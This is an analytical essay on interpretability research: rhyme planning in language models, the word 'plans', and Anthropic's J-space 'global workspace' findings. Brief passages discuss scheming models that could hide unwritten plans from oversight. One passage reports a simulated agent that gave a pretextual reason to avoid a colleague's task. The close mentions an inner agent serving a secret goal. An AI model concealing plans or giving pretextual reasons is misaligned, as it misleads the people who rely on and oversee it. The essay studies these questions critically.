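Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the idea into a definition. (Ameisen had also worked on the Claude study.) On their definition, a model plans if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. It causes the model to produce that word or concept later than the next token.
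2. It causes the model to produce words in between that make the later one fit.

They call the first condition forward planning and the second backward planning. Being able to predict a later word from the activations is not enough to show planning. A program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is easy to predict far in advance, but it doesn't need a plan. The first condition alone is not enough either. When a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", a representation of Austin may already be present at "Texas" and cause the last word, but the model would probably have produced "is" without that representation.

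A very small hypothetical program can meet both conditions. At the line break, it stores one number for "rabbit" and one for "habit". After "His hunger was", it outputs "like a starving" if the number for "rabbit" is larger and "a powerful" if the number for "habit" is larger. It then ends the line with the word that has the larger number.

| | Number for "rabbit" | Number for "habit" | Rest of the line |
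|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 | 2 | like a starving rabbit |
| "Rabbit" set to 0 | 0 | 2 | a powerful habit |

If the program always wrote "like a starving", whatever the numbers were, it would meet only the first condition.

At each new token, attention heads can bring in information from the line break, and this affects which word comes next. Nothing in this computation runs backwards from the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude "reasons backwards" from the planned word, but "backwards" describes the order in which a person would explain the line, starting with "rabbit" and then asking what could lead up to it.

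A poet who plans to end on "rabbit" usually wants the lines to rhyme. She may have weighed the word against others, and she can give it up if no good line leads there. She can tell a friend about her plan or come back to it the next day. In the Claude study, features for two candidate words were active at once, which is slight evidence of alternatives but doesn't show that the model weighed one against the other.

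The injections count against the idea that the plan serves a purpose. "Green" does not rhyme with "light", so a poet who wanted a rhyme would reject it, but the model usually wrote a line that led to the injected word. The comparison is slightly unfair, since nobody has injected a word into a poet's plans. Still, the injections show that the features can direct a line even when this prevents the rhyme they are supposed to produce.

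Some human planning is less deliberate than the poet's. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people plan words ahead in ordinary speech. Someone who says "an accountant" has to choose "an" before saying "accountant", and normally does so without considering alternatives. Hanna and Ameisen's definition is much closer to this kind of planning than to the poet's.

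### Looking for the plan in other models

Hanna and Ameisen's first test was also the choice between "a" and "an". They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-weight model chose "an" more than 80 per cent of the time when it was required, and features for words like "accountant" were active beforehand. Switching these features off made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five helped models that had failed, while multiplying random features did not.

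One might object that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that they found the same kind of planning where this is much less plausible, such as when a model has to choose "is" before "1" in a sentence about how many dogs are left. This is good evidence that both conditions can hold, though only over a distance of one or two words.

The researchers found much less planning in couplets. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but even they seldom planned far ahead, and their features for the rhyme did not influence the words before it. When the researchers steered the models towards a chosen word in prose, both kinds of planning appeared and grew stronger with model size. The models can therefore write towards a word they are given, though they rarely do so for a rhyme of their own.

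Maar and colleagues are more confident, and call implicit planning "universal" after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activations over first lines with each ending, then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages. One model had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

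They applied the steering either at the line break or at the last word of the first line, whichever worked better. Steering at the last word is close to editing the prompt. If the vector at "wing" becomes more like the vector for "light", a model that computes the rhyme only at the end of the second line will also produce a word in "-ight". The change in the middle of the second line is better evidence of planning. But lines that end in "-ight" may also be about different subjects, such as the moon or the dark, and the steering could have carried over the subject along with the rhyme.

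In a further test, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had each model supply the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line did make that rhyme more likely. Some of this effect could again come from the subject, since a line about birds is likely to end in "sing" with or without a plan.

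In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the two positions separately. They replaced the activations at each position with those from the same first line ending in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table gives the share of second lines that rhymed with the different word when they replaced the activations in every layer at once.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
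|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B resembles Claude, although probes could predict the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest model of each of the three families. In Qwen and Llama, that information has almost no effect on the rhyme, like the tone of the sentence in the tiny network that chose between "has" and "have". Ma and Rui found the same pattern with steering, so the choice of method does not explain why they and Maar and colleagues reached different conclusions. The two teams differ mostly in what they count as a plan.

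In Gemma-3-27B, the effect moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this to five attention heads. When they replaced only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, the rhyme changed in 57 per cent of lines, compared with 63 per cent when they replaced the whole vector at the best layer. These figures are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts.

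Even the Gemma result is weaker than the one for Claude. Ma and Rui changed the rhyme and checked only whether the last word matched it. The five heads might just copy the sound of "fright" to the line break, where later steps can use it. That would produce the same result even if nothing at the line break favoured "night" over "light" or affected the words in between.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first reported that the Claude finding replicated in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one example, injecting a feature for "around" raised the probability of that word from almost zero to 46 per cent, but only at one position, which matched the sharp peak in the Claude study. But that position was the end of the prompt, where the model was about to output the rhyming word. An injection there can raise the word's score directly, without any plan.

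In July 2026, after reviews and further experiments, Jacopin added a correction stating that interventions at the line break have no effect in these two models, and renamed the "planning site" the "commitment site". The first version had mentioned that the positions differed but treated this as a detail. The shared name probably made it easier to mistake two different findings for one.

The full claim is that a model settles on a particular rhyming word many tokens ahead and writes towards it. So far, the evidence for this comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

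### Names that promise an ability

The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned in 1976 about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. A programmer who names a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to feel that the program understands, although the name doesn't change what the program does. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) relay the warning in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI.

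Lindsey and colleagues are less open to this charge than McDermott's programmer. They had expected improvisation, they labelled their features before measuring the effects of changing them, and their experiments could have produced evidence against planning. McDermott's warning applies better when other researchers adopt the word "planning" and use it for whatever they find in another model.

According to Freire and colleagues, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) used an automated measure of human-like framing and found that it appears in a growing share of sentences in the abstracts of papers on computer science and language models. This doesn't necessarily mean the papers contain more mistakes, because more of them may now be about conversational systems, which are hard to describe without such language.

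Ibrahim and Cheng are also concerned about assumptions that can remain after the wording changes, because they affect which questions researchers ask and how they test models. The question "Where's the plan?" may be an example, because it presupposes that a plan has a location, as if the model had to decide on the rhyme at a particular moment. In Qwen and Llama, the rhyme depends throughout on the last word of the first line, and there may be no such moment.

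People also describe human beings in terms used for machines, which Freire and colleagues call mechanomorphism. This can make a comparison between people and networks look better supported than it is. If psychologists already describe a person's planning as a computation over stored goals, a stored vector in a network will sound like the same thing, even if nobody has compared the two.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares research on "scheming" by AI systems with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. According to *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), the paper objects that researchers observe some behaviour, give it a label from everyday psychology, and then treat the label as proof of the mental state.

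The word "planning" can lead readers to the same inference. Hanna and Ameisen say the danger of scheming is one reason to study planning, because a model that plans without writing the plan down might go unnoticed. They don't claim to have found scheming, and their results wouldn't support it. A scheming model has to keep a goal over many steps and find another way to reach it when something blocks it. A feature that makes a model write "an" instead of "a" does neither, although it meets their definition of planning.

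### Does successful prediction justify the verb?

Taraz and colleagues take this objection seriously but keep the human words because, they argue, those words predict what AI agents do. In their simulated company, agents assign tasks on behalf of employees. One agent learns from private messages that its user, Alice, wants to avoid working with a colleague, Bob. Another colleague, George, asks whether Alice is free at 4 pm. Bob then proposes 4 pm, his only free slot, for the first meeting of his task.

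In 8 out of 10 runs, Alice's agent, which was based on GPT-5.6 Sol, treated the appointment with George as fixed and gave it as a reason not to take Bob's task. When the messages contained no wish to avoid Bob, the agent usually suggested moving the appointment. "It is trying to avoid Bob" fits both results and helps predict what would happen if George cancelled. Taraz and colleagues argue that someone who works out an agent's goal from the first half of a run can predict the second half far better than someone who doesn't. They are taking Dennett's intentional stance, and they make no claim about what goes on in the agent's mind.

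Their argument works for a system that pursues one goal in several ways. A "rabbit" feature doesn't do this. When it is active, it raises some scores and lowers others, and saying that it wants the line to end in "rabbit" doesn't help us predict anything more.

"Claude plans its rhymes" is harder to classify, because its subject is the whole model but the evidence for it comes from inside the model. Dennett's stance can't provide that evidence, because "Claude wants the lines to rhyme" predicts a rhyme whether the model plans or improvises. In the injection experiments the stance makes the wrong prediction, since a model that wanted a rhyme should not have written "green", which doesn't rhyme.

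A narrower version of the defence does apply to components. If the features at the line break are a plan, suppressing them should change the middle of the line as well as its last word. It did, and improvisation gives no reason to expect this. But Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions predict the result equally well. Other things people associate with planning, such as having a purpose or being able to change one's mind, need separate evidence.

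### What is known about the effect of wording

There is little evidence on whether mental verbs change what readers believe, though critics of these verbs often assume they do. Freire and colleagues conclude that it is hard to say how much effect human-like framing has, because few of the studies they reviewed varied it directly. Many of the other studies used short tasks or measured people only once.

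The experiments that do vary the wording have mixed results. Petersen and Almor found that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument affected how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. Cohn and colleagues had a system refer to itself either as "I" or as "the system". The wording made no difference to how human-like people found the system overall, and it had small effects, sometimes in opposite directions, on how accurate or risky they thought it was. Araujo found that a chatbot with a human name and an informal style seemed more human than a machine-like one, but the experiment could not show which change was responsible.

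Technical knowledge may not protect people either. In another study that Freire and colleagues describe, students who spent a week in programming workshops came to see the voice assistant Alexa as more intelligent and to feel closer to it. They did not see it as significantly less human-like.

All of these studies are about people who use AI systems or judge them from outside. A researcher reading about attribution graphs may be less easily misled by a verb, or more easily if the verb influences the next experiment. Kambhampati and colleagues, cited by Freire and colleagues, argue that calling a model's intermediate text "reasoning" has led even experts to overestimate models and pursue questionable research. Jacopin's correction is a small example of how this can happen, though a single case can't show how often it does.

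The critics lack evidence that the word "plans" misleads researchers, but a direct test would be easy to run. One group of researchers could read an account of the Claude experiments that uses the word, and another could read the same account without it. Both groups would then predict whether the model would accept an ending that doesn't rhyme, and whether changing the line break would affect a Llama model. If the first group made more mistakes, that would support the critics' objection.

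### Rewriting the claim

Freire and colleagues recommend writing "the AI generates" instead of "the AI thinks". They also suggest that "the AI system's output contains that answer" is safer than saying that the system knows it. Neither substitution works here. "Claude generates rhymes" is true of a model that improvises, so it leaves out the whole discovery. A replacement has to describe what happens inside the model:

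*In some poems, the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break include features that make a particular last word more likely, along with words that lead up to it. Changing these features at the line break can change both.*

"Lead up to" can stand for a comparison of probabilities, though it might seem to reintroduce a planner because it suggests a means to an end. "Rabbit" is more likely after "His hunger was like a starving" than after "His hunger was a powerful". Anyone can measure this by giving a model both fragments without the first line, much as Maar and colleagues did.

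The new version predicts the results of the experiments at least as well as the old one. But it loses the contrast with improvisation that "plans" conveys in one word, and it suggests fewer questions that researchers can test. Someone who hears that a model plans will want to know whether it can plan two rhymes at once, or find another ending if the first becomes impossible. They would be less likely to think of these questions after reading about features that raise the probability of a word.

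But the longer version includes the qualifier "in some poems" and doesn't suggest that the model wants a rhyme. A writer can get most of the benefits of both versions by giving the longer one once as the definition of "plans" and using the word afterwards, provided that it keeps the same meaning when the discussion turns to scheming.

### Five questions about "plans"

Unlike "reads", which refers to a single operation, "plans" refers to a pattern of causes in which activations at one position influence both a later word and the words leading up to it. The pattern is specific enough to test, and many different calculations could produce it.

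If we describe this pattern instead of saying that the model "plans", we still predict everything the experiments have confirmed. But we would no longer expect the model to try another ending if something blocked the first, and that has not been tested.

The explanation doesn't need an inner planner, since features for a sound activate features for words with that sound. But it is incomplete, because the attribution graph takes the attention weights as given and so doesn't explain why heads bring the sound of "grab it" to the line break. Ma and Rui identified five heads that do this in Gemma-3-27B, but that doesn't explain how the heads come to attend to the right word.

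Claude uses the information at the line break, at least in the poems where the interventions worked, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B show almost no sign of doing so.

Someone who compared Claude to a poet would correctly predict that the middle of its line depends on the ending, though the same prediction mostly failed for Qwen-3's couplets. That person would also expect Claude to reject an ending that doesn't rhyme, but Claude didn't do so in most of the poems where researchers injected one.

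## The claim that Claude has a global workspace

A rhyme that Claude computes before writing the line is an unspoken intermediate result. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had found a general format for such results in its models, and compared it to the information that a person is conscious of. The news site Axios reported this under the headline *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), which makes Claude sound like someone who built a room to think in. The research paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), is about vectors, but its terms "workspace" and "broadcast" come from a theory of consciousness in the human brain.

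### Fame instead of a theatre

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache later helped develop a version of it for the brain. They summarise the theory in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of three commentaries that Anthropic invited.

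According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, for tasks such as recognising faces or keeping one's balance. They work in parallel, unconsciously and largely cut off from one another. The workspace connects them by making any information that enters it available for all of them to act on. Someone who becomes aware of a burning smell can say so, remember the toast and walk to the kitchen. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of the smell is just having that information available throughout the brain in this way.

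The workspace can hold very little at once, which is why people who are concentrating on one thing can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit. Information also enters it suddenly. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, activity either dies away or spreads widely and sustains itself, which Dehaene and Naccache call "ignition". A barely visible image usually produces either the full response or almost none.

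Describing a workspace as a place where information goes on display suggests a stage with an audience. Dennett called this picture the "Cartesian theatre" and rejected it because the spectator would be another homunculus. He compared consciousness to fame instead, and Dehaene and Naccache adopt his phrase "fame in the brain". A singer is famous because many people know her songs and talk about her, without anyone having to inspect her and declare her famous. Similarly, information could be conscious because it affects many processes at once. Each process can be as simple as the demon that multiplied and added to detect an A.

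### How the Jacobian lens works

Experimenters usually find out whether someone was conscious of something by asking them to report it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for directions in the residual stream that tend to make a model say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Their method, the Jacobian lens, has three steps for each layer:

1. Take a text and calculate how a tiny change to each number in the vector at one position would change each number in the final layer's vectors, at that position and every later one. A table of such rates of change is a Jacobian.
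2. Average these tables over many positions and 1,000 texts, which leaves one matrix for the layer.
3. Multiply this matrix by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for every token. The product has one row per token, and each row is a direction in the residual stream, the "J-lens vector" for that token.

To read an activation h, the researchers apply the averaged matrix J, the usual rescaling step and the unembedding W:

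softmax(W · norm(J · h))

They then sort the tokens by score and look at the top of the list.

The averaging matters because the same direction can have different effects in different texts. In this invented example, we nudge the activations in one direction and measure how much the scores of two words change.

| Text | Change for "spider" | Change for "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| A question about how many legs a spider has | 1 | 4 |
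| A story set in a dusty cellar | 5 | 0 |
| A list of small animals | 6 | −1 |
| Average | 4 | 1 |

If we used only the first text, we would label the direction "eight", but the average gives "spider". An older method, the logit lens, leaves out the averaged matrix and applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer, as if the later layers changed nothing. The two methods give very similar results near the end of the model and differ more in earlier layers.

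In roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens produces mostly unreadable lists, and in the last few layers it shows the next token. The researchers call the layers in between "the workspace".

There are more tokens than numbers in the residual stream's vector, so with enough J-lens vectors one could build almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, and none in a negative amount. The J-space is the set of points that can be built this way. It isn't a compartment of the network. It isn't a subspace in the mathematical sense either, because the sum of two of its points can require 50 vectors. A commenter in *A global workspace in language models*, a forum discussion of the paper, had met several readers confused about this.

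The researchers also use J-lens vectors to change what a model computes. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", they can swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Spiders, sums and Spanish

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, "spider" appears in the lens's list, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to "6". On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

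Swapping the hidden step (here, the animal) took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer (the number), as we would expect if the model uses the animal to find the number. If the animal swap had worked only because the "spider" vector contains some of "8", it would have been replacing one answer with another, and both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

Longer calculations leave a series of intermediate results. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 highest about 71 per cent of the way through the model, 42 a little later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. The researchers also found a planned rhyme in Sonnet 4.5, which had written "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they swapped the planned "fight" for "light", the model wrote "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so this example meets both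 of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning.

These experiments show that J-lens vectors have effects, but other directions might work just as well. To check, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activations for many concepts and split each activation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. They asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, and swapped one sport for another using either part, scaled to the same size. The new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials with the J-space part and 5 per cent with the remainder. When they also kept later layers from putting the new sport back into the J-space, the rate for the remainder fell to zero.

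Other tasks do not depend on the J-space. In the next experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and a question about it, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations at the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
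| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens's lists about equally often in every task, but only some of the answers depended on it. Similarly, a probe could find the tone in the tiny network, but the network's verb didn't depend on it.

The swap left the passage unchanged, so the model could still have used J-lens vectors there when it continued in Spanish. A test with line lengths is more convincing. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place although no numbers appeared in the lens's lists. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and a swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked for only the first letter of that number, the same swap changed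 "F" to "S". The model must have had information about the length in all three tasks, but that information appeared in the J-space only when the question required it.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. Removing them across the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden step to near zero, but hardly affected judgements of sentiment or grammar. The removal did less harm on mathematics problems when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

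The researchers describe the tasks that the model can still do without the J-space as "automatic". They suggest that, for language models, the word could even be defined as not needing the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks don't need it would be true by definition. The claim can be tested only if someone classifies the tasks beforehand, which is difficult. The researchers count one-step recall of facts as automatic, and the model could still answer multiple-choice questions about facts after the ablation. But on trivia questions without options, the ablated Sonnet 4.5 scored well below an intact Haiku 4.5.

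### Twenty-five vectors, six words

The researchers estimate that about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once in the workspace layers, and that these vectors account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

The 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because several can relate to the same one. After the model read only the word "shark", for example, the lens's list included "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean". To count separate ideas, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model long lists of unrelated words and checked the lens at each comma. Only about six of the words read so far were among the top 25 in at least one workspace layer. At a single layer, the number was one or two.

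When a list contained words from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words appeared after the model had read only the first few. The researchers interpret this as a representation of the category, expressed as the names of its members. When the list moved on to colours, the animal names mostly disappeared.

Dehaene and Naccache at first thought the J-space could hold far more than human working memory, which they put at three or four items. Later estimates of the J-space's capacity are closer to the human figure, but they depend on how one counts. All of the estimates may also leave out concepts that have no single-token name.

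### Where the comparison with the brain breaks down

Several differences between the brain and a transformer belong to what Hesse called the negative analogy. In the brain, loops between distant regions sustain the workspace's contents. A transformer has no loops within a forward pass, the single run through its layers that produces one token. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can carry out the same steps as a loop, but only as many as it has layers, and that a model can take more steps by writing tokens and processing them. This is a good answer for short calculations, but Dehaene and Naccache point out that the brain is active even when nothing happens around it, whereas a transformer only responds to input.

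The theory also requires specialised modules for the workspace to connect. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of clearly separate modules in Claude. The theory predicts dedicated neurons with long fibres, but the J-space consists of directions in the same numbers that carry everything else. Dehaene and Naccache regard this difference as important for neuroscience but largely irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious.

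The evidence for ignition is mixed. After the first draft of the commentary called for a test, Gurnee and colleagues added one that blended the starting vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, they stayed close to the activations for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This resembles one part of ignition, but a sharp switch is easy to produce. In a softmax with two options, changing the difference between their scores from −5 to 5 moves one option's weight from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent. Ignition in the brain also involves activity that amplifies and sustains itself, which this test could not show.

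A transformer doing the 1-2-AX task could attend back to the digit's position when needed, so its workspace, unlike the gated store, doesn't have to hold anything from one token to the next. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and forms no lasting memories of its conversations. Even the viewpoint that appears in the J-space depends on the later stages of training.

The analogy suggested new experiments. Dehaene and Naccache proposed one based on conditioning, in which people seem to need awareness to link two events separated by a gap. To test Claude, the researchers used sequences in which the first word determined the last, such as "violin" at the start and "river" at the end. Preliminary results suggest that removing J-space content makes Claude worse at completing the sequence when other words separate the first and last, but not when the two are adjacent.

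In another experiment, a passage mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country it implied or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when it had to name a different country, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the way the prefrontal cortex suppresses a tempting response. The result also shows why "disposed to say" describes only an average, since a vector that usually makes "France" more likely helped make it less likely here.

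None of this shows whether Claude experiences anything. Gurnee and colleagues take no position, while Dehaene and Naccache expect the question to disappear once science explains how conscious information is processed. In the second commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that interpretability research has yet produced. But they remain highly uncertain, partly because experience may depend on something that researchers take for granted in theories of the human brain, such as living cells.

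### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin and colleagues separate three claims that readers could easily run together, each stronger than the one before:

- **Privileged set:** some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- **Privileged stream:** these representations also form a unified whole, for example because they compete for limited room or because the same mechanisms carry all of them.
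- **Full workspace:** the stream also connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them.

They think the experiments strongly support a privileged set. A stream is less certain, because representations used for arithmetic and those used for creative writing could be available for separate reasons and have little to do with each other. The limited capacity and the chain from 21 to 42 to 49 are some evidence of a stream, but nobody has yet explained how information enters the J-space. A full workspace would also require modules, which Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't shown.

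Butlin and colleagues also worry that the method may produce part of the result. The Jacobian lens selects directions with a large average effect on a model's output, and such directions probably have large effects inside the model too, so it is less surprising that later layers respond to them strongly. One of the paper's comparisons uses randomly rotated J-lens vectors, which keep their angles to one another but lose their connection to words. Rotation probably also removes much of their influence, so this comparison doesn't rule out the worry. A better one would use directions that affect the final layer equally strongly without favouring any particular word.

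The Spanish experiment is harder to explain away like this, because influence alone doesn't predict its results. A direction that makes a model say "Spanish" need not determine which currency the model names, and the direction could have affected how the model continued the passage but didn't.

Outside critics have objected more strongly. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel calls the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". According to the newsletter *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he also argues that the paper drops most of the theory's requirements and keeps those that naturally come with being able to report something. This is a fair criticism of the term "global workspace", given the missing modules and loops, but less fair to the experiments, since the hidden "spider" changed an answer without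 the model reporting it.

According to the newsletter, Hoel also argues that the logit lens already finds much of the same structure and that the researchers drew the boundaries of the workspace after seeing the data. Gurnee and colleagues concede both points, at least in part. The agreement between the two lenses is a reason to doubt that the new method deserves so much attention, but it makes the structure more credible. In the test with blended countries, a measurement that didn't involve the lens also showed a change at the lower boundary.

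*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, a January 2026 preprint, assessed several models against six markers of a workspace. It found at most partial evidence in the models, and more evidence in deployed systems that use tools. Whether Claude has a workspace may therefore depend on whether "Claude" means the network or the product built around it.

### What a replication found

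The third commentator, Neel Nanda, leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated parts of the study on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 short texts to build the lens.

| Test | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model reports | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Keeping a concept active while copying a sentence | Moderate success |
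| Dividing the layers into distinct blocks | Similar blocks, but less clear |
| Finding and swapping English words behind answers in other languages | Success |
| Swapping the hidden step in questions about facts | Some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Finding planned rhymes | Failure |
| Finding intermediate results in arithmetic | Failure |

Nanda considers this a replication of the core claims, and suggests that the failures may be due to mistakes by his team or to a weaker model. The result for hidden steps is harder to interpret, because "France" and "Paris" may share a direction for being French, so swapping the country could change the capital without any intermediate step. In Claude, the two swaps worked at different depths, which counted against this explanation. Nanda suspects that the questions used with Qwen were too easy to rule it out. His replication is therefore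 stronger evidence that verbalisable representations exist than that models reason with them.

He accepts that claim anyway, partly because of the evidence from Claude and partly because he already expected something similar. To work out (3 + 4) × 2 in one forward pass, a model has to represent the 7 somewhere, although the 7 appears in neither the question nor the answer. When a model processes the name "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" before the text has shown which of them will be relevant. If many later calculations may use the same fact, representing it in the same direction each time is efficient. Some of those calculations lead to outputting the word, so a lens based on output can find the direction.

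Nanda calls the result a working memory or "cognitive space" and expects the J-space only to approximate it. He says he isn't qualified to judge the comparison with a global workspace and finds it the least interesting of the paper's claims. He is right that the finding doesn't need the comparison. "Working memory" is a borrowed term too, but he uses it to mean only that a model keeps intermediate results in directions that many calculations can use.

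The independent project *JLence* has rebuilt the method for four open models with about 1.5 to 9 billion weights, and checked its Jacobians against the effects of small changes to the activations. Checks like these confirm that the Jacobians were calculated correctly, but don't show that the results were interpreted correctly.

Nanda's team also looked at Qwen's single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does this mean". These tokens tended to appear in the lens's lists at ambiguous sentences, such as crossword clues and puns. Steering against the tokens' vectors made the model less likely to recognise "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun. The lens shows only that the activations resemble those that, on average, make the phrase more likely, and people often write this phrase after something unclear, so the result does not establish that Qwen was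 asking itself a question. The steering worked only when applied across several positions, and removing the vectors had little effect. Nanda calls the results preliminary.

### Who reads the workspace?

The J-space is part of the activity of the network called Claude, and in the ablation the researchers removed some of that activity. Anthropic's summary for general readers describes this with the words "we prevented Claude from using its J-space", as if Claude were a separate user who consults the J-space and might have to manage without it.

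Gurnee and colleagues' account is closer to Dennett's idea of fame. Later feed-forward blocks and attention heads use what is in the workspace. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent all changed to match, although no part of the network looked at "China" and understood it. Over a wider range of prompts, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They worked best for countries and badly for number words, so some concepts have broader influence than others.

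"Broadcast" still needs a definition, because in one sense a transformer broadcasts everything in the residual stream. The researchers therefore measured how strongly later parts of the network respond to different vectors. In the workspace layers, feed-forward blocks amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions.

Broadcast heads are supposed to do something similar between positions. Gurnee and colleagues gave this name to the top 1 per cent of heads in the workspace layers, based on how much each head lengthens J-lens vectors and whether its output for one word still resembles that word's vector more than any other's. A head fails the second test if, for example, its output for "spider" is closest to the vector for "web".

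A cut-off of 1 per cent will produce some broadcast heads in any network. The better evidence is that the heads chosen for J-lens vectors scored higher than those chosen in the same way for other kinds of vector, and removing them had specific effects. In one test, the researchers added a vector such as "lightning" to the activations at the user's message and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It named the right concept in 54 per cent of trials with the broadcast heads intact and in 9 per cent without them. Removing the same number of random heads did not reduce the rate. In ordinary text, removing the broadcast heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5 per cent of positions.

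Butlin and colleagues find this inconclusive because the scores are averages, so each head might carry only part of the J-space. Even so, we don't need a homunculus to explain the heads, since they work like any other attention heads.

Nobody has explained the earlier step, which makes a line's length appear in the J-space when the model is asked for it but not when the model only has to continue the text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest "some analog of attentional selection" but say they haven't identified the mechanism. The central executive also left selection unexplained, and the learned gate partly explained it. The J-space has no similar account yet, so "selection" is still only a name for an unknown mechanism.

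### Five questions about "workspace" and "broadcast"

"Workspace" refers to a set of activation patterns, which anyone with the model's weights can calculate, and "broadcast" means that later components respond strongly to those patterns. "Entering the workspace" doesn't yet refer to a specific operation.

We could replace "workspace" with "a few word-related directions that carry intermediate results" and still predict the swaps. The theory led to the tests with blended countries and gaps between words, which the plainer description probably would not have. But the word "workspace" also makes people expect a separate compartment surrounded by modules.

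The components that respond to J-lens vectors don't need to understand them. But the explanation could still rely on a hidden agent to choose what enters the J-space, because nobody has described how that selection happens.

Claude uses the word "Spanish" in its J-space to name an author, but not to continue the passage, so each use has to be tested with its own intervention. The replication on Qwen also shows that a result for one model may not hold for another.

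Two predictions borrowed from theories of the brain, flexible use and limited capacity, have held up reasonably well, though the measured capacity depends on the counting method. The prediction of sudden entry into the workspace has partial support. A forward pass has no self-sustaining loops by design, and the experiments have not shown separate modules.

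## Whether an inner agent stands behind the assistant

What selects the contents of Claude's J-space is unknown, but the selection involves only word-related patterns. Some accounts of language models propose an inner agent that does more, such as choosing which character the model presents to users or holding a goal that the character secretly serves. A popular cartoon shows the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, wearing a mask. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) treats the shoggoth view as one end of a range and defends a more modest claim that fits several views in that range.

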